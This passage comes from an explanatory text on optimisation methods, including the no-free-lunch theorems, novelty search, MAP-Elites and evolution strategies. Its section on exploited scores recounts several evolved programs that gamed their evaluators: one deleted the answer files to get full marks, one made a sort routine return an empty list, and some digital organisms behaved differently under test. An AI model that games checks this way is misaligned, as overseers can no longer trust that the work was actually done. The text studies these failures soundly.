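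The genetic algorithm was slow at least partly because of hitchhiking. Suppose one string completes its first block while its second block is 00101101. It scores higher than most, so its copies soon fill the population, all carrying the same four zeros. Strings with a better second block die out. Crossover between copies cannot repair the zeros, because both parents have them, so they remain until mutations change them.

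To find out how fast a genetic algorithm could be, Mitchell and colleagues analysed an idealised version that has the target blocks specified in advance. It draws random strings and saves each completed block the first time it appears. Each random string tests all eight blocks at once, whereas a single flip tests only one, so the idealised algorithm needs only about 256 × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/8) evaluations, or roughly 700. Nobody could use it in practice because it requires knowing the answer beforehand, but it shows how much hitchhiking slows a real population.

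They then designed a new problem, R4, to reduce hitchhiking. It has 16 blocks. A string reaches the first level when it completes one block, the second when it completes a particular pair, the third when it completes a group of four, and the fourth when it completes a group of eight. Each new level raises the score by only 0.2. The genetic algorithm and the hill climber took about equally long to reach the first level. The genetic algorithm was much faster at reaching the second and third, and it reached the third about twice as often. Neither reached the fourth within a million evaluations.

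This is weak evidence for crossover, and Mitchell and colleagues called the results preliminary. The new score also made the problem harder for the hill climber. On R1 it never loses a finished block, but on R4 a second finished block adds nothing unless it completes a pair, so the hill climber can lose the first block without lowering its score.

### No free lunch

Results like these raised the question of whether one method could be the best for all problems. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that none is, if all possible problems count equally. Take a finite set of candidates, a finite set of possible scores, and every function f that assigns a score to each candidate. Let d be a sequence of scores that a search might see in its first m evaluations, with no candidate evaluated twice. Then for any two search algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$:

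$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2)$$

Any measure of success that depends only on the scores seen therefore has the same average for both algorithms.

A case with three candidates, A, B and C, and scores of 0 or 1 shows why. There are eight possible functions. The first search always tries A, B and C in that order. The second also starts with A, but tries C next if A scored 0. When A scores 1, both succeed at once. The other four functions give these results:

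| Scores of A, B and C | First search finds a 1 on trial | Second search finds a 1 on trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | never | never |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |

Each search does better than the other once. After A scores 0, B scores 1 in as many of the remaining possible functions as C does, so no rule for choosing between them can help. The same argument works for any number of candidates. Averaged over all functions, a search that moves towards high scores does no better than one that moves towards low scores.

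The standard reply is that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all functions. There are 2 to the power 1,048,576 ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to every string of 20 bits, and fewer than 2 to the power 1,000 of them can be computed by a program shorter than 1,000 bits. Almost all functions therefore have no description much shorter than a full list of their values, and neighbouring candidates have unrelated scores. But reversing a section of a 400-city tour keeps 398 of its 400 links, so neighbouring tours usually have similar lengths.

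The reply is sound, but it doesn't show that any particular method suits a given problem. A needle-in-a-haystack problem, for example, has a very short description, yet no method that uses only the scores has a realistic chance of solving it.

### Three landscapes compared

The difference that a score can make is clearest when the search stays the same. The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, the single-string search that flips each of n bits with probability 1/n, takes very different average times on three artificial landscapes:

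| Landscape | Score of a string | Growth of average time | Trials for 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting ones | the number of ones | n log n | at most about 1,410 |
| Needle | 1 for all ones, otherwise 0 | 2 to the power n | about 10 to the power 30 |
| Trap | the number of ones, but n + 1 for all zeros | n to the power n | about 10 to the power 200 |

For counting ones, suppose k bits are still wrong. A trial flips one particular wrong bit and nothing else with probability (1/n)(1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 1/(en). The chance of an improvement is at least k/(en), so the average wait is at most en/k trials. Adding these bounds for k from 1 to n gives en(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n), which grows like n log n.

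The algorithm can't be much faster than this. About 50 of the 100 bits are wrong at the start, and each of them must flip at least once. After 390 trials, on average one of those 50 has never flipped.

The needle's score gives no information about where the target is. The trap is worse, because its score leads the search away from the target. From almost any random start, the search climbs to the string of all ones. The only better string is all zeros, and reaching it requires flipping all n bits in one trial, when each bit flips with probability 1/n. Restarts hardly help, since almost every new start leads to the same string. A search that always preferred the lower score would find the best string quickly here, but would fail on counting ones.

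### The conditions for success

The first condition is fast scoring, because even an easy landscape needs many trials. Setting 100 bits correctly takes on the order of 1,000 trials. A computer can run these quickly, but at one trial a day they would take about three years. Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose problems where a computer could update the score quickly after each change. In one, they rearranged the 98 chips on a module of an IBM computer by swapping their positions. Annealing tried 250,000 swaps in 12 minutes and cut the estimated wire length by about 10% compared with the designers' layout.

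The second condition is that small changes mostly have small effects, as Minsky's heuristic connection requires. GSAT's formula with 430 clauses has 100 variables and three variables per clause, so each variable appears in about 13 clauses. Flipping one variable leaves the other 417 or so clauses unchanged.

A search also needs a score that rewards partial solutions. The Royal Road formula shows how much longer the search takes when more bits must be right before the score rises. On a 64-bit string, the hill climber that flips one bit at a time needs about 260 trials if every correct bit scores. It needs about 6,550 if only complete blocks of eight score, and more than 540,000 if the blocks have 16 bits. If only the whole string scores, it needs about 18 billion billion.

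Finally, the search must be able to reach improvements with the changes it can make. Selman and Kautz found a case where it could not, a formula that encoded the colouring of a 50-point graph. Basic GSAT failed in all 1,000 tries of 1,000 flips each, although a backtracking program solved such problems easily. Almost every try ended with the same clauses unsatisfied. Satisfying them would have broken a larger number of other clauses, so leaving them unsatisfied always gave a better score.

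Restarting could not fix this because the fault was in the score. Selman and Kautz gave every clause a weight of 1 and, after each failed try, added 1 to the weight of every clause still unsatisfied. The weights of these clauses eventually grew large enough to change which flips scored best, and 80 of the 1,000 tries then found a solution. Selman and Kautz could change the weights freely because an assignment that satisfies every clause gets the highest possible score whatever the weights are.

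## Searches that exploited or were misled by their scores, from the 1990s to 2018

GSAT's score for the graph-colouring formula led the search away from solutions that would have scored highest. In other projects, the search easily reached a very high score, but the winning candidate was useless.

People often confuse these two failures. A score is misspecified if the designer would not want the highest-scoring of all possible candidates, as with the test score in the school example. It is deceptive if the designer would want that candidate but a search that follows the score is unlikely to reach it, as on the trap landscape.

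A longer or broader search may eventually overcome a deceptive score. If the score is misspecified, the designer has to change the evaluator, because more searching only gives more chances to find an evaluator exploit, a candidate that scores highly by using a flaw in the evaluator.

### Falling creatures and empty lists

In 1994 the computer artist Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. To evolve walking, he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures that evolved were tall and rigid, and they fell over instead of walking. Some also somersaulted to travel further. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) recount this in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of such cases that first appeared in 2018.

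A rigid pole ten metres tall that topples about its foot moves its centre five metres, an average of half a metre per second over ten seconds. If some walking creature could have scored higher than the best falling one, the falling creatures were a local optimum and the score was deceptive. If none could, the score was misspecified. Sims's remedy of letting each creature settle before he started measuring worked in either case.

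Sims's simulator calculated movement in short time steps, and the errors grew when something moved fast. As a result, creatures that quickly twitched small body parts swam at impossible speeds. He had to correct the simulated physics before realistic swimming evolved.

Correcting a score can also open a new loophole. Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved, so he switched to scoring the greatest height reached by the block that had started nearest the ground. Some creatures then seemed to jump nearly ten times as high, and Krcah found out why only by watching them. Each was a heavy head on a long thin pole, which fell head first and swung its foot into the air.

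Similar exploits appeared in ordinary software. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code, with the number of passed tests as the score. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, programs were scored on how closely their output matched correct answers stored in files. After several generations many programs suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers read the code and found that the programs were still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and the evaluator gave every program full marks when the files were missing.

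Lehman and colleagues point out that people write such tests with human programmers in mind. A programmer asked to repair a sorting routine would be unlikely to submit one that returns nothing, so nobody had thought to test for that.

Charles Ofria of Michigan State University had a similar problem when he tried to stop digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose. The test always used the same inputs, and some mutants survived it by not copying when they received those inputs.

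Ofria then drew the test inputs at random, from the same distribution as the real ones. This helped, but some mutants now performed speed-boosting tasks only part of the time. A mutant that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing. He solved this by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

### Circuits evolved on real hardware

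Scores measured on real hardware can also be flawed. Paul Layzell wanted to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit whose output alternates at a steady rate, using ten transistors and no capacitors. A computer set the switches that connected the transistors, measured the real circuit's output, and bred each new generation from the best circuits. In preliminary runs, Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation. These runs failed because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so the search had no promising circuits to breed from at the start. He then also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise.

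With this score, 10 of 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, report that some other high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably, and that an oscilloscope showed a weak signal with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. These circuits had apparently amplified radio waves from computers in the laboratory, with the tracks of the circuit board acting as an aerial. The credit for noise, which had solved another problem with the score, caused this one. The evaluator sampled each output for only two milliseconds, and the radio signals seem to have been steady enough for that long.

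The successful oscillators had hidden dependencies too. When the experimenters replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the output frequency changed by as much as 30%. Some circuits stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

The best-known case of such dependence is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells a computer can reconfigure (Thompson, 1996, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 cells and no clock. This looked very hard because each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts 100,000 nanoseconds.

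Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that configured the cells. The score was the difference between the circuit's average output voltages for the two tones. A population of 50 evolved for 5,000 generations. Each test took five seconds, and the whole run took two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

Thompson then fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value to see which ones mattered. The circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells. A few of these had no connected path to the output, yet performance dropped when he fixed them. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked perfectly only within the range of about 10°C in which the population had evolved.

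Thompson moved the population to another region of the same chip to test how much the circuit depended on its particular piece of silicon. The best candidate's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. He reported no test on a second chip, though people often retell the story as if he had.

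Lehman and colleagues classify this circuit as a result that exceeded expectations, which seems right because it did what Thompson had asked for. The score would be misspecified for a manufacturer, who needs a circuit that works on any chip and in hot weather. Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, which would have made those requirements part of the score.

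### What a collection of anecdotes can show

Lehman and colleagues assembled their collection by sending a call to the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes from more than 50 researchers. The anecdotes come from the people who ran the experiments, so the details should be fairly reliable. The collection shows that exploits occur in many different systems and describes how particular ones worked.

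It gives no rate, however. Researchers sent in the runs that had surprised them, the organisers picked from those, and nobody counted the uneventful runs. The selection also misses exploits that nobody noticed. Lehman and colleagues think that misspecified scores are probably the most common source of surprise in the field, but this is an experienced opinion, not a count. (A sequel, *AI Finds A Way*, followed in 2026.)

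People made most of these discoveries by examining the winning candidate, whether by watching the creature, reading the program or connecting an oscilloscope. Occasionally the score itself made them suspicious. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the brakes that bring aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied forces so large that the simulator's numbers overflowed and sometimes came out as zero, which the evaluator counted as a very gentle landing. Selecting the highest score is also statistically unreliable, because the top scorer is often a candidate whose score contains a large error in its favour.

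### Novelty search

The score in Thompson's experiment had also misled the search. Circuits that merely copied the input to the output scored slightly above zero because of small measurement effects, and the search got stuck on them. He adjusted the constants in the score until these circuits scored zero.

Such repairs require the designer to know where the search is going wrong. Kenneth Stanley found a more general approach by accident on a website called Picbreeder, where users choose the pictures they like and the program mutates and recombines them to make the next set. Stanley was breeding a picture of an alien's face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and looked like the wheels of a car. He soon bred it into a recognisable car. A search that scored pictures by their resemblance to a car would probably have discarded the alien's face.

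Joel Lehman and Stanley turned the idea into an algorithm called novelty search, first published in 2008. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that a score often fails to reward stepping stones, the intermediate candidates on the way to a solution. Their example is the woven finger trap, which tightens when people pull their fingers apart. People must first push their fingers further in to escape.

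Novelty search ignores progress towards the goal and rewards candidates for doing something new:

1. The designer chooses a behaviour measure, a list of numbers that describes what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, this can be the position where it stopped.
2. The algorithm runs each new candidate and records its behaviour.
3. It finds the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates. The average distance to these k neighbours is the candidate's novelty score.
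4. If the novelty score is above a threshold, the candidate enters the archive permanently.
5. The candidates with the highest novelty scores produce the next generation.
6. The search stops when a candidate reaches the goal.

For a candidate x with nearest neighbours μ₁ to μₖ, the novelty score is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Suppose earlier robots stopped at (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (8, 3), and k is 2. Lehman and Stanley used the squared distance between stopping points in their mazes. A new robot that stops at (2, 2) is at squared distances of 1 and 1 from its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is the mean, 1. For a robot that stops at (8, 7), the distances are 16 and 72, so its novelty is 44. If the goal is at (3, 3), behind a wall, a score for closeness to the goal would rank the first robot higher, though it may be in a dead end, while novelty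 search ranks the second higher. Once several robots have stopped near (8, 7), however, another that stops there scores low, and the highest scores go to robots that stop elsewhere.

The search could wander endlessly through new behaviours, but Lehman and Stanley expected many practical tasks to allow only a limited number of them. For example, many different neural networks drive a robot into the same corner, and these all count as one behaviour. The archive also discourages the search from returning to behaviours it has already covered, whereas a random walk often returns to them.

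### The maze and walking experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots with distance sensors and a rough compass towards the goal. The search had to find a neural network that could drive a robot through the maze. They evolved the networks with NEAT, an existing method that starts with small networks and gradually adds nodes and connections. They compared three ways of scoring with otherwise identical settings, for up to 250,000 evaluations per run:

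| | Closeness to the goal | Novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze, average evaluations | 56,334 | 18,274 | not reported |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

(A later passage of the same paper gives 4 of 40 for closeness in the hard maze.) In that maze, dead ends lead towards the goal, and a robot must first move well away from the goal to reach it. Scoring by closeness worked no better than scoring at random. Successful runs of novelty search took 35,109 evaluations on average.

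Variations on the hard maze experiment showed how much the behaviour measure matters. Recording a robot's position 200 times during its run, instead of only at the end, gave each behaviour 400 numbers but did not significantly slow the search. Dividing the maze into a grid of 16 squares, and treating all robots in one square as the same, made the search about three times slower, but it still worked. Novelty search did much worse when the behaviour measure was the closeness score, solving the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. That measure treats two robots as identical if they are equally far from the goal, even on opposite sides of the maze, so after finding a robot in a dead end, the search may overlook another at the same distance that could lead to a solution.

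The second task was to make a simulated two-legged robot walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. A distance score favours robots that fall a long way forwards over robots that start to swing their legs but fall early. The behaviour measure was the position of the robot's centre of mass at each second. Over 50 runs of each method, robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for robots from the distance score. The best distances were 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively. More than 40% of the runs scored by distance ended with robots that took fewer than four steps.

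Later work confirmed the maze result on harder mazes. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports that, in the hardest maze, novelty search found a solution in 48 of 100 runs, while scoring by closeness to the goal and scoring at random found none. Surprise search, a related method that rewards departures from predicted behaviour, succeeded in 67 runs.

### MAP-Elites

Novelty search does not reward improving a solution once it has found one. A robot that walks badly in a new direction can score higher than one that walks well in a familiar direction. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, still scores candidates on performance but restricts which ones compete with each other.

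The designer chooses the score and a few features of interest. For a robot, the score might be speed, and the features height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges gives a grid of cells, such as "tall and light". The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Generate some random candidates, measure their performance and features, and place each in the matching cell. If several belong in one cell, keep the best.
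2. Pick a filled cell at random and make an altered copy of its occupant.
3. Measure the copy's performance and features.
4. Place the copy in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or its occupant performs worse. Otherwise discard the copy.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose the fastest robot so far is short and runs at 5 metres per second. An altered copy with longer legs runs at only 1 metre per second. Hill climbing would discard the copy, but MAP-Elites keeps it if no faster robot of its height and weight has been found. Further changes to the copy may then produce a fast tall robot, or a new kind of short robot that is faster than the original.

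This is why the method can get round a deceptive score. Mouret and Clune cited a 2015 experiment by Anh Nguyen and colleagues, in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than separate searches for each cell did. Mouret and Clune also claimed that it often finds a better overall solution than leading search algorithms, but they called their data preliminary and said they would redo every experiment.

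In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to fill a grid with ways of walking for a six-legged robot, so that it could quickly find one that still worked after damage. The grid was arranged by the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground. MAP-Elites filled even the cell in which no foot ever touched the ground, which the team had thought impossible, by finding a way for the robot to turn onto its back and walk on its elbows.

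Filling such a grid takes many evaluations. Six features with five ranges each produce 15,625 cells. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018), co-written by Mouret, identifies this as the method's drawback and proposes a way to reduce the number of evaluations. MAP-Elites also does nothing to correct a misspecified score, because each cell still goes to the highest-scoring candidate.

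### The case against ambitious objectives

Lehman and Stanley drew a much wider conclusion from their experiments, that to achieve the highest goals "you must be willing to abandon them". They argued that the more ambitious the goal, the less its stepping stones resemble it, and the harder it is to write a score that rewards those stepping stones.

Picbreeder provides some further support. According to *NOVELEAT*, a student paper on combining novelty with objectives, Brian Woolley and Stanley used pictures that users had bred as targets for an evolutionary algorithm in 2011, and the algorithm could not reproduce them to the same level of sophistication. However, the experimenters chose targets that users had already reached. A fair test would also check whether users without a target could arrive at a picture that someone else had chosen in advance, and they would presumably almost always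 fail.

The maze results show that one particular score was deceptive. Lehman and Stanley measured the straight-line distance to the goal, through the walls. A score based on the length of the remaining route would have improved steadily up to the goal. Writing such a score requires knowing the route, which nobody does for an ambitious goal, but other objectives are possible without a complete map. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) reports competitive results on the same mazes with a redesigned objective that never measures novelty. New behaviour emerged as a by-product of how the experimenters set up the rewards and the environment.

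Another objection is that the behaviour measure brings an objective back in. Lehman and Stanley acknowledged that they recorded where the robot stopped because the task was to reach a place. Someone who did not know the task might have recorded the robot's top speed or its number of turns, and novelty search would have collected fast robots and spinning robots. The choice of measure had a large effect, as successes fell from 39 in 40 runs to 11 when closeness replaced position. The coarse grid and the 400 numbers show that the details can vary a lot, but both of those measures still record position. So novelty search requires less knowledge than a good score does, because the designer has to know which differences matter but not which direction is better.

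Novelty search also fails when new behaviour is too easy to produce. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could drive off into empty space. A robot could then reach a new stopping point by changing direction slightly, without getting any better at steering round walls. Novelty search solved this version in only 5 of 100 runs, and scoring by closeness solved it in 2, which is not significantly different. Mouret and Clune state that novelty search generally does not work well in very large behaviour spaces. Size is probably not the whole explanation, because novelty search had no trouble with 400 numbers per behaviour in the enclosed maze, where walls still limited what a robot could do.

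The wider claim therefore goes beyond the evidence. Lehman and Stanley designed their mazes to be deceptive, and neither the mazes nor the walking task shows how many ambitious goals have deceptive scores. But the experiments show that rewarding difference can work far better than rewarding apparent progress when the score is deceptive, the environment limits what candidates can do, and the behaviour measure distinguishes the stepping stones. Lehman and Stanley warned against concluding that novelty search is "better" than searching for an objective, and suggested using it to find approximate solutions that a search using an ordinary score could then refine. Mouret had already tried a combination in 2009, when he repeated the maze experiment with a different evolutionary algorithm. Rewarding novelty alone solved the maze fastest, but rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal produced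 more exact solutions.

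## Selection compared with gradient descent, from 2001 to 2023

Most of the searches described so far use a score only to decide whether to keep a candidate, so they lose most of the information in the scores of rejected candidates. Some evolution strategies instead combine all the scores, good and bad, to estimate which direction of change would raise the score. This makes them closely related to gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks.

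### Estimating a gradient from scores

Let a candidate be a list of n numbers, θ, with score F(θ). The evaluator returns only scores, and F may have jumps where no gradient exists. The method therefore works with a smoothed score, the average over random perturbations of θ:

$$J(\theta) = E[F(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)]$$

Here ε is a list of n independent normal draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the size of the perturbation. The same average is an integral over all the points x where a perturbed candidate can land:

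$$J(\theta) = \int F(x)\,p(x-\theta)\,dx, \qquad p(u) \propto e^{-|u|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Changing θ moves the bell curve p and leaves F where it is, so only p needs differentiating. Its derivative with respect to θ is p(x − θ)(x − θ)/σ². Since x − θ equals σε, the gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,E[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon]$$

So a computer can estimate the gradient of the smoothed score without differentiating F. It draws perturbations, multiplies each by its score, averages the results and divides by σ. Researchers have used this estimator under several names since at least 1992, as Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) note in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*.

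Smoothing helps with small plateaus, but wide ones remain a problem. Suppose the score is 0 on one side of a threshold and 1 on the other. The raw score has no useful gradient, but the smoothed score has a slope of 0.24/σ at σ from the threshold. At 6σ, the slope is about 40 million times smaller.

Smoothing can also change which solution is best. With σ = 1, a bell-shaped spike of height 10 and width 0.1 shrinks to a height of about 1, while a hill of height 5 and width 10 keeps nearly all its height. A large σ therefore favours solutions that still work after small changes to their parameters.

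The evolution strategy's earlier problem of reducing x² + y² from (4, 3) gives a two-parameter example, here with σ = 1. The score is minus the error, and its true gradient is (−8, −6). Smoothing lowers this score by the same amount everywhere, so it doesn't change the gradient. A single draw gives a poor estimate. The draw (0.5, −0.8) has a score of −25.09 and contributes (−12.5, 20.1), which points the wrong way in y. Most of that contribution comes from the general level of the scores, whose effect cancels out only over many draws.

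Salimans and colleagues reduced this noise by testing every perturbation in both directions, ε and −ε. Half the difference between the two scores, divided by σ, then multiplies ε. The same five draws that the earlier example used give:

| Draw ε | Error at (4, 3) + ε | Error at (4, 3) − ε | Half the difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.8) | 25.09 | 26.69 | 0.8 | (0.40, −0.64) |
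| (−1.2, 0.3) | 18.73 | 34.33 | 7.8 | (−9.36, 2.34) |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 35.57 | 16.37 | −9.6 | (−8.64, −3.84) |
| (−0.6, −1.1) | 15.17 | 37.97 | 11.4 | (−6.84, −12.54) |
| (1.3, −0.2) | 35.93 | 17.53 | −9.2 | (−11.96, 1.84) |

The average is (−7.28, −2.57), about 17 degrees from the true direction. Moving by a tenth of this estimate reduces the error from 25 to 18.2, while a tenth of the true gradient would reduce it to 16. The third and fifth draws made the error worse, but they contribute as much to the estimate as the others because a bad score in one direction is a reason to move in the opposite one.

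### Why the cost grows with the number of parameters

Each pair of scores measures the slope along one random line. A random line often lies close to the gradient when there are two parameters, but with a million parameters the line is almost always nearly at right angles to the gradient, so most of each pair's contribution is noise.

On a smooth slope with gradient g, a pair contributes (g·ε)ε. This equals g on average, but its mean squared length is n + 2 times that of g. Averaging over P pairs reduces the noise, and the correlation between the estimate and the true gradient comes to about

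$$\rho \approx \sqrt{\frac{P}{P+n}}$$

For a million parameters, 100 pairs give a correlation of 1%, 10,000 pairs give 10%, and a million pairs give 71%.

If the error depends only on the distance to the target, a step of the best length in the estimated direction removes a fraction ρ² of the squared distance. A single pair of evaluations therefore removes about 1/n of it, and halving the distance takes about 1.4n pairs, or 2.8n evaluations. This is little better than the 3.4n trials that the (1+1) evolution strategy needs on the same landscape. Estimating a gradient still takes a number of evaluations proportional to n, though it lets many computers score candidates at the same time. An exact gradient takes only a few times as much computation as one score, however large n is.

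The number of parameters, n, can overstate the difficulty, though. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which every input appears twice. This doubles the number of parameters but makes the problem no harder, because noise that raises one copy of a parameter and lowers the other by the same amount doesn't change the output. The difficulty depends roughly on the number of directions that affect the score. *How to Guess a Gradient* (Singhal, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) found that a network's gradients lie in a predictable subspace with far fewer dimensions, which depends on the network's architecture and the inputs to each layer. Evaluations of perturbations outside that subspace are therefore mostly wasted.

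### What CMA-ES adds

The perturbations so far have been equally large in every direction. This works badly when the good solutions lie along a narrow valley. Steps short enough to stay inside the valley make very slow progress along it, and giving each parameter its own step size doesn't help if the valley runs diagonally.

Hansen and Ostermeier (2001), in *Completely Derandomized Self-Adaptation in Evolution Strategies*, addressed this with covariance matrix adaptation, or CMA-ES. The method draws its perturbations from a normal distribution whose shape, a matrix C, changes during the search. The aim is to make steps like the successful ones more likely. In its basic form the update is

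$$C \leftarrow (1-c)\,C + c\,pp^{T}$$

where c is a small learning rate and p describes recent successful movement. Suppose C starts with equal variance of 1 in every direction, c is 0.2, and p is (1, 1). After one update the variance is 1.2 along that diagonal and 0.8 across it. If p stays the same for ten updates, the perturbations extend about four times as far along the diagonal as across it.

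For p, Hansen and Ostermeier used a fading sum of recent steps, called the evolution path, in which opposite steps cancel and repeated ones add up. If they had used only the latest successful step, a search that zigzagged across the valley would have widened its perturbations in the wrong direction, because ppᵀ is the same for a step and its opposite. They used a similar path to set the overall step size, which Rechenberg had set with the one-fifth rule. If this path is longer than random selection would produce, the steps have been going the same way and should be larger.

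In Hansen and Ostermeier's simulations, CMA-ES and the plain strategy performed comparably only when all directions were equally steep. They report that with moderate differences in steepness, CMA-ES can be expected to search three to ten times faster. On badly scaled problems with interacting parameters, it was usually faster by several orders of magnitude. The covariance matrix plays a similar role to the curvature information that some gradient methods use, but CMA-ES obtains it purely by ranking candidates.

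The matrix has n(n + 1)/2 separate entries, which is 55 for ten parameters and about 5.4 trillion for a network with 3.3 million. The method also has to change each entry more slowly as the number of entries grows, because each round of selection provides only limited information. The 2017 experiments therefore went back to perturbations of equal size in every direction.

### Evolution strategies for robots and games

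Many researchers believed that evolutionary methods stopped working at around 10,000 parameters. Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI changed this view by using the estimator to train much larger networks for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act. Their networks controlled simulated robots or played Atari video games from the screen image. The score was the total reward in one attempt, or episode.

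Standard methods also compute gradients here, but they cannot differentiate the game. Policy-gradient methods make the network's actions partly random, then raise the probability of actions that led to high rewards. They face Minsky's credit-assignment problem, so the noise in their gradient estimate grows roughly in proportion to T, the number of actions in an episode. An evolution strategy perturbs the network only once per episode, so this source of noise doesn't grow with T.

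Salimans and colleagues also found a way to spread the work over many computers. Sending a perturbation of a million numbers would be slow, but a computer can regenerate it from the short random seed that produced it. Each computer had the others' seeds, so the computers needed to exchange only their scores to calculate the same update.

One machine with 18 processor cores took about 11 hours to train a simulated humanoid to walk. Eighty machines with 1,440 cores in total took 10 minutes, so speed rose almost in proportion to the hardware.

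The tests compared the method with two policy-gradient methods, A3C and TRPO. On 51 Atari games, it scored higher than A3C on 23 and lower on 28. It used a billion frames of play per game, compared with A3C's 320 million, but about the same amount of computation, because it did not calculate gradients. With 720 processors, training took about an hour per game. On the simulated robots, it matched TRPO's final performance. The experience it needed to do so ranged from 0.3 times as much as TRPO on a swimming task to almost eight times as much on a two-legged walker.

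These results depended on changes to the networks. In some Atari games, a randomly perturbed network tended to take the same action whatever was on the screen. Nearly all candidates then scored the same, as on Minsky's mesas. Salimans and colleagues fixed this by normalising the signals inside the network, which made its actions more sensitive to small differences in the image.

### How closely the estimate follows the gradient

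The result was puzzling because estimating a gradient in a million dimensions should require a huge number of evaluations. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, where a computer can calculate the exact gradient and compare it with the estimate.

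Their network had 3,274,634 parameters. For each update, they scored 10,000 perturbed copies (σ = 0.002) on the same batch of 50 images. The gradient they estimated from the scores had an average correlation of only 3.9% with the true gradient for that batch. After 2,000 updates, however, the network recognised 96.99% of the test digits, compared with 98.69% for ordinary gradient descent.

The formula above predicts this correlation. It gives 3.9% if the 10,000 perturbations formed 5,000 mirrored pairs, as in the original OpenAI method. Zhang and colleagues also found that they needed about 274,000 perturbations for a correlation of 20%, and the formula gives 20% for that number too.

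Such a weak correlation can be enough because the useful part stays similar from one update to the next, while the errors change. At 3.9%, the noise in one update is about 26 times as long as the useful part. Over many updates, the total useful part grows in proportion to the number of updates, but the total noise grows only with the square root of that number. If the gradient kept the same direction, the two totals would be equal after about 660 updates. This is only a rough guide, because the gradient changes direction as the network learns. Gradient descent is also noisy, since true gradients from two different batches had a correlation of only 39%.

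To check that noise was the only important difference, Zhang and colleagues ran gradient descent with random noise added until its correlation with the true gradient matched that of the evolution strategy. Given the same batches, the two learning curves were almost identical, even in their small fluctuations. This much faster stand-in allowed longer tests of 40,000 updates, with these results:

| Method | Test accuracy |
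|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 99.11% |
| Gradient descent with noise, 20% correlation | 98.99% |
| Gradient descent with noise, 4% correlation | 98.39% |

The evolution strategy needed a lot of computation to reach its good accuracy. Each update required scoring the network on a batch 10,000 times, while an exact gradient takes about as much computation as three or four scorings. Zhang and colleagues did not recommend the method where exact gradients are available. The case for it is stronger in reinforcement learning, where standard methods also have to estimate their gradients.

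Zhang and colleagues warned that MNIST might not represent other problems, even ones of similar size. They used a very small perturbation size, σ, which makes the smoothed score almost the same as the original. Noisy tasks may need larger perturbations, and the search then follows the gradient of a smoothed score that differs noticeably from the original. Since 2025, researchers have applied evolution strategies to language models with billions of parameters.

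### Hill climbing as noisy gradient descent

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that hill climbing with small enough mutations also follows a gradient on average, without combining thousands of scores.

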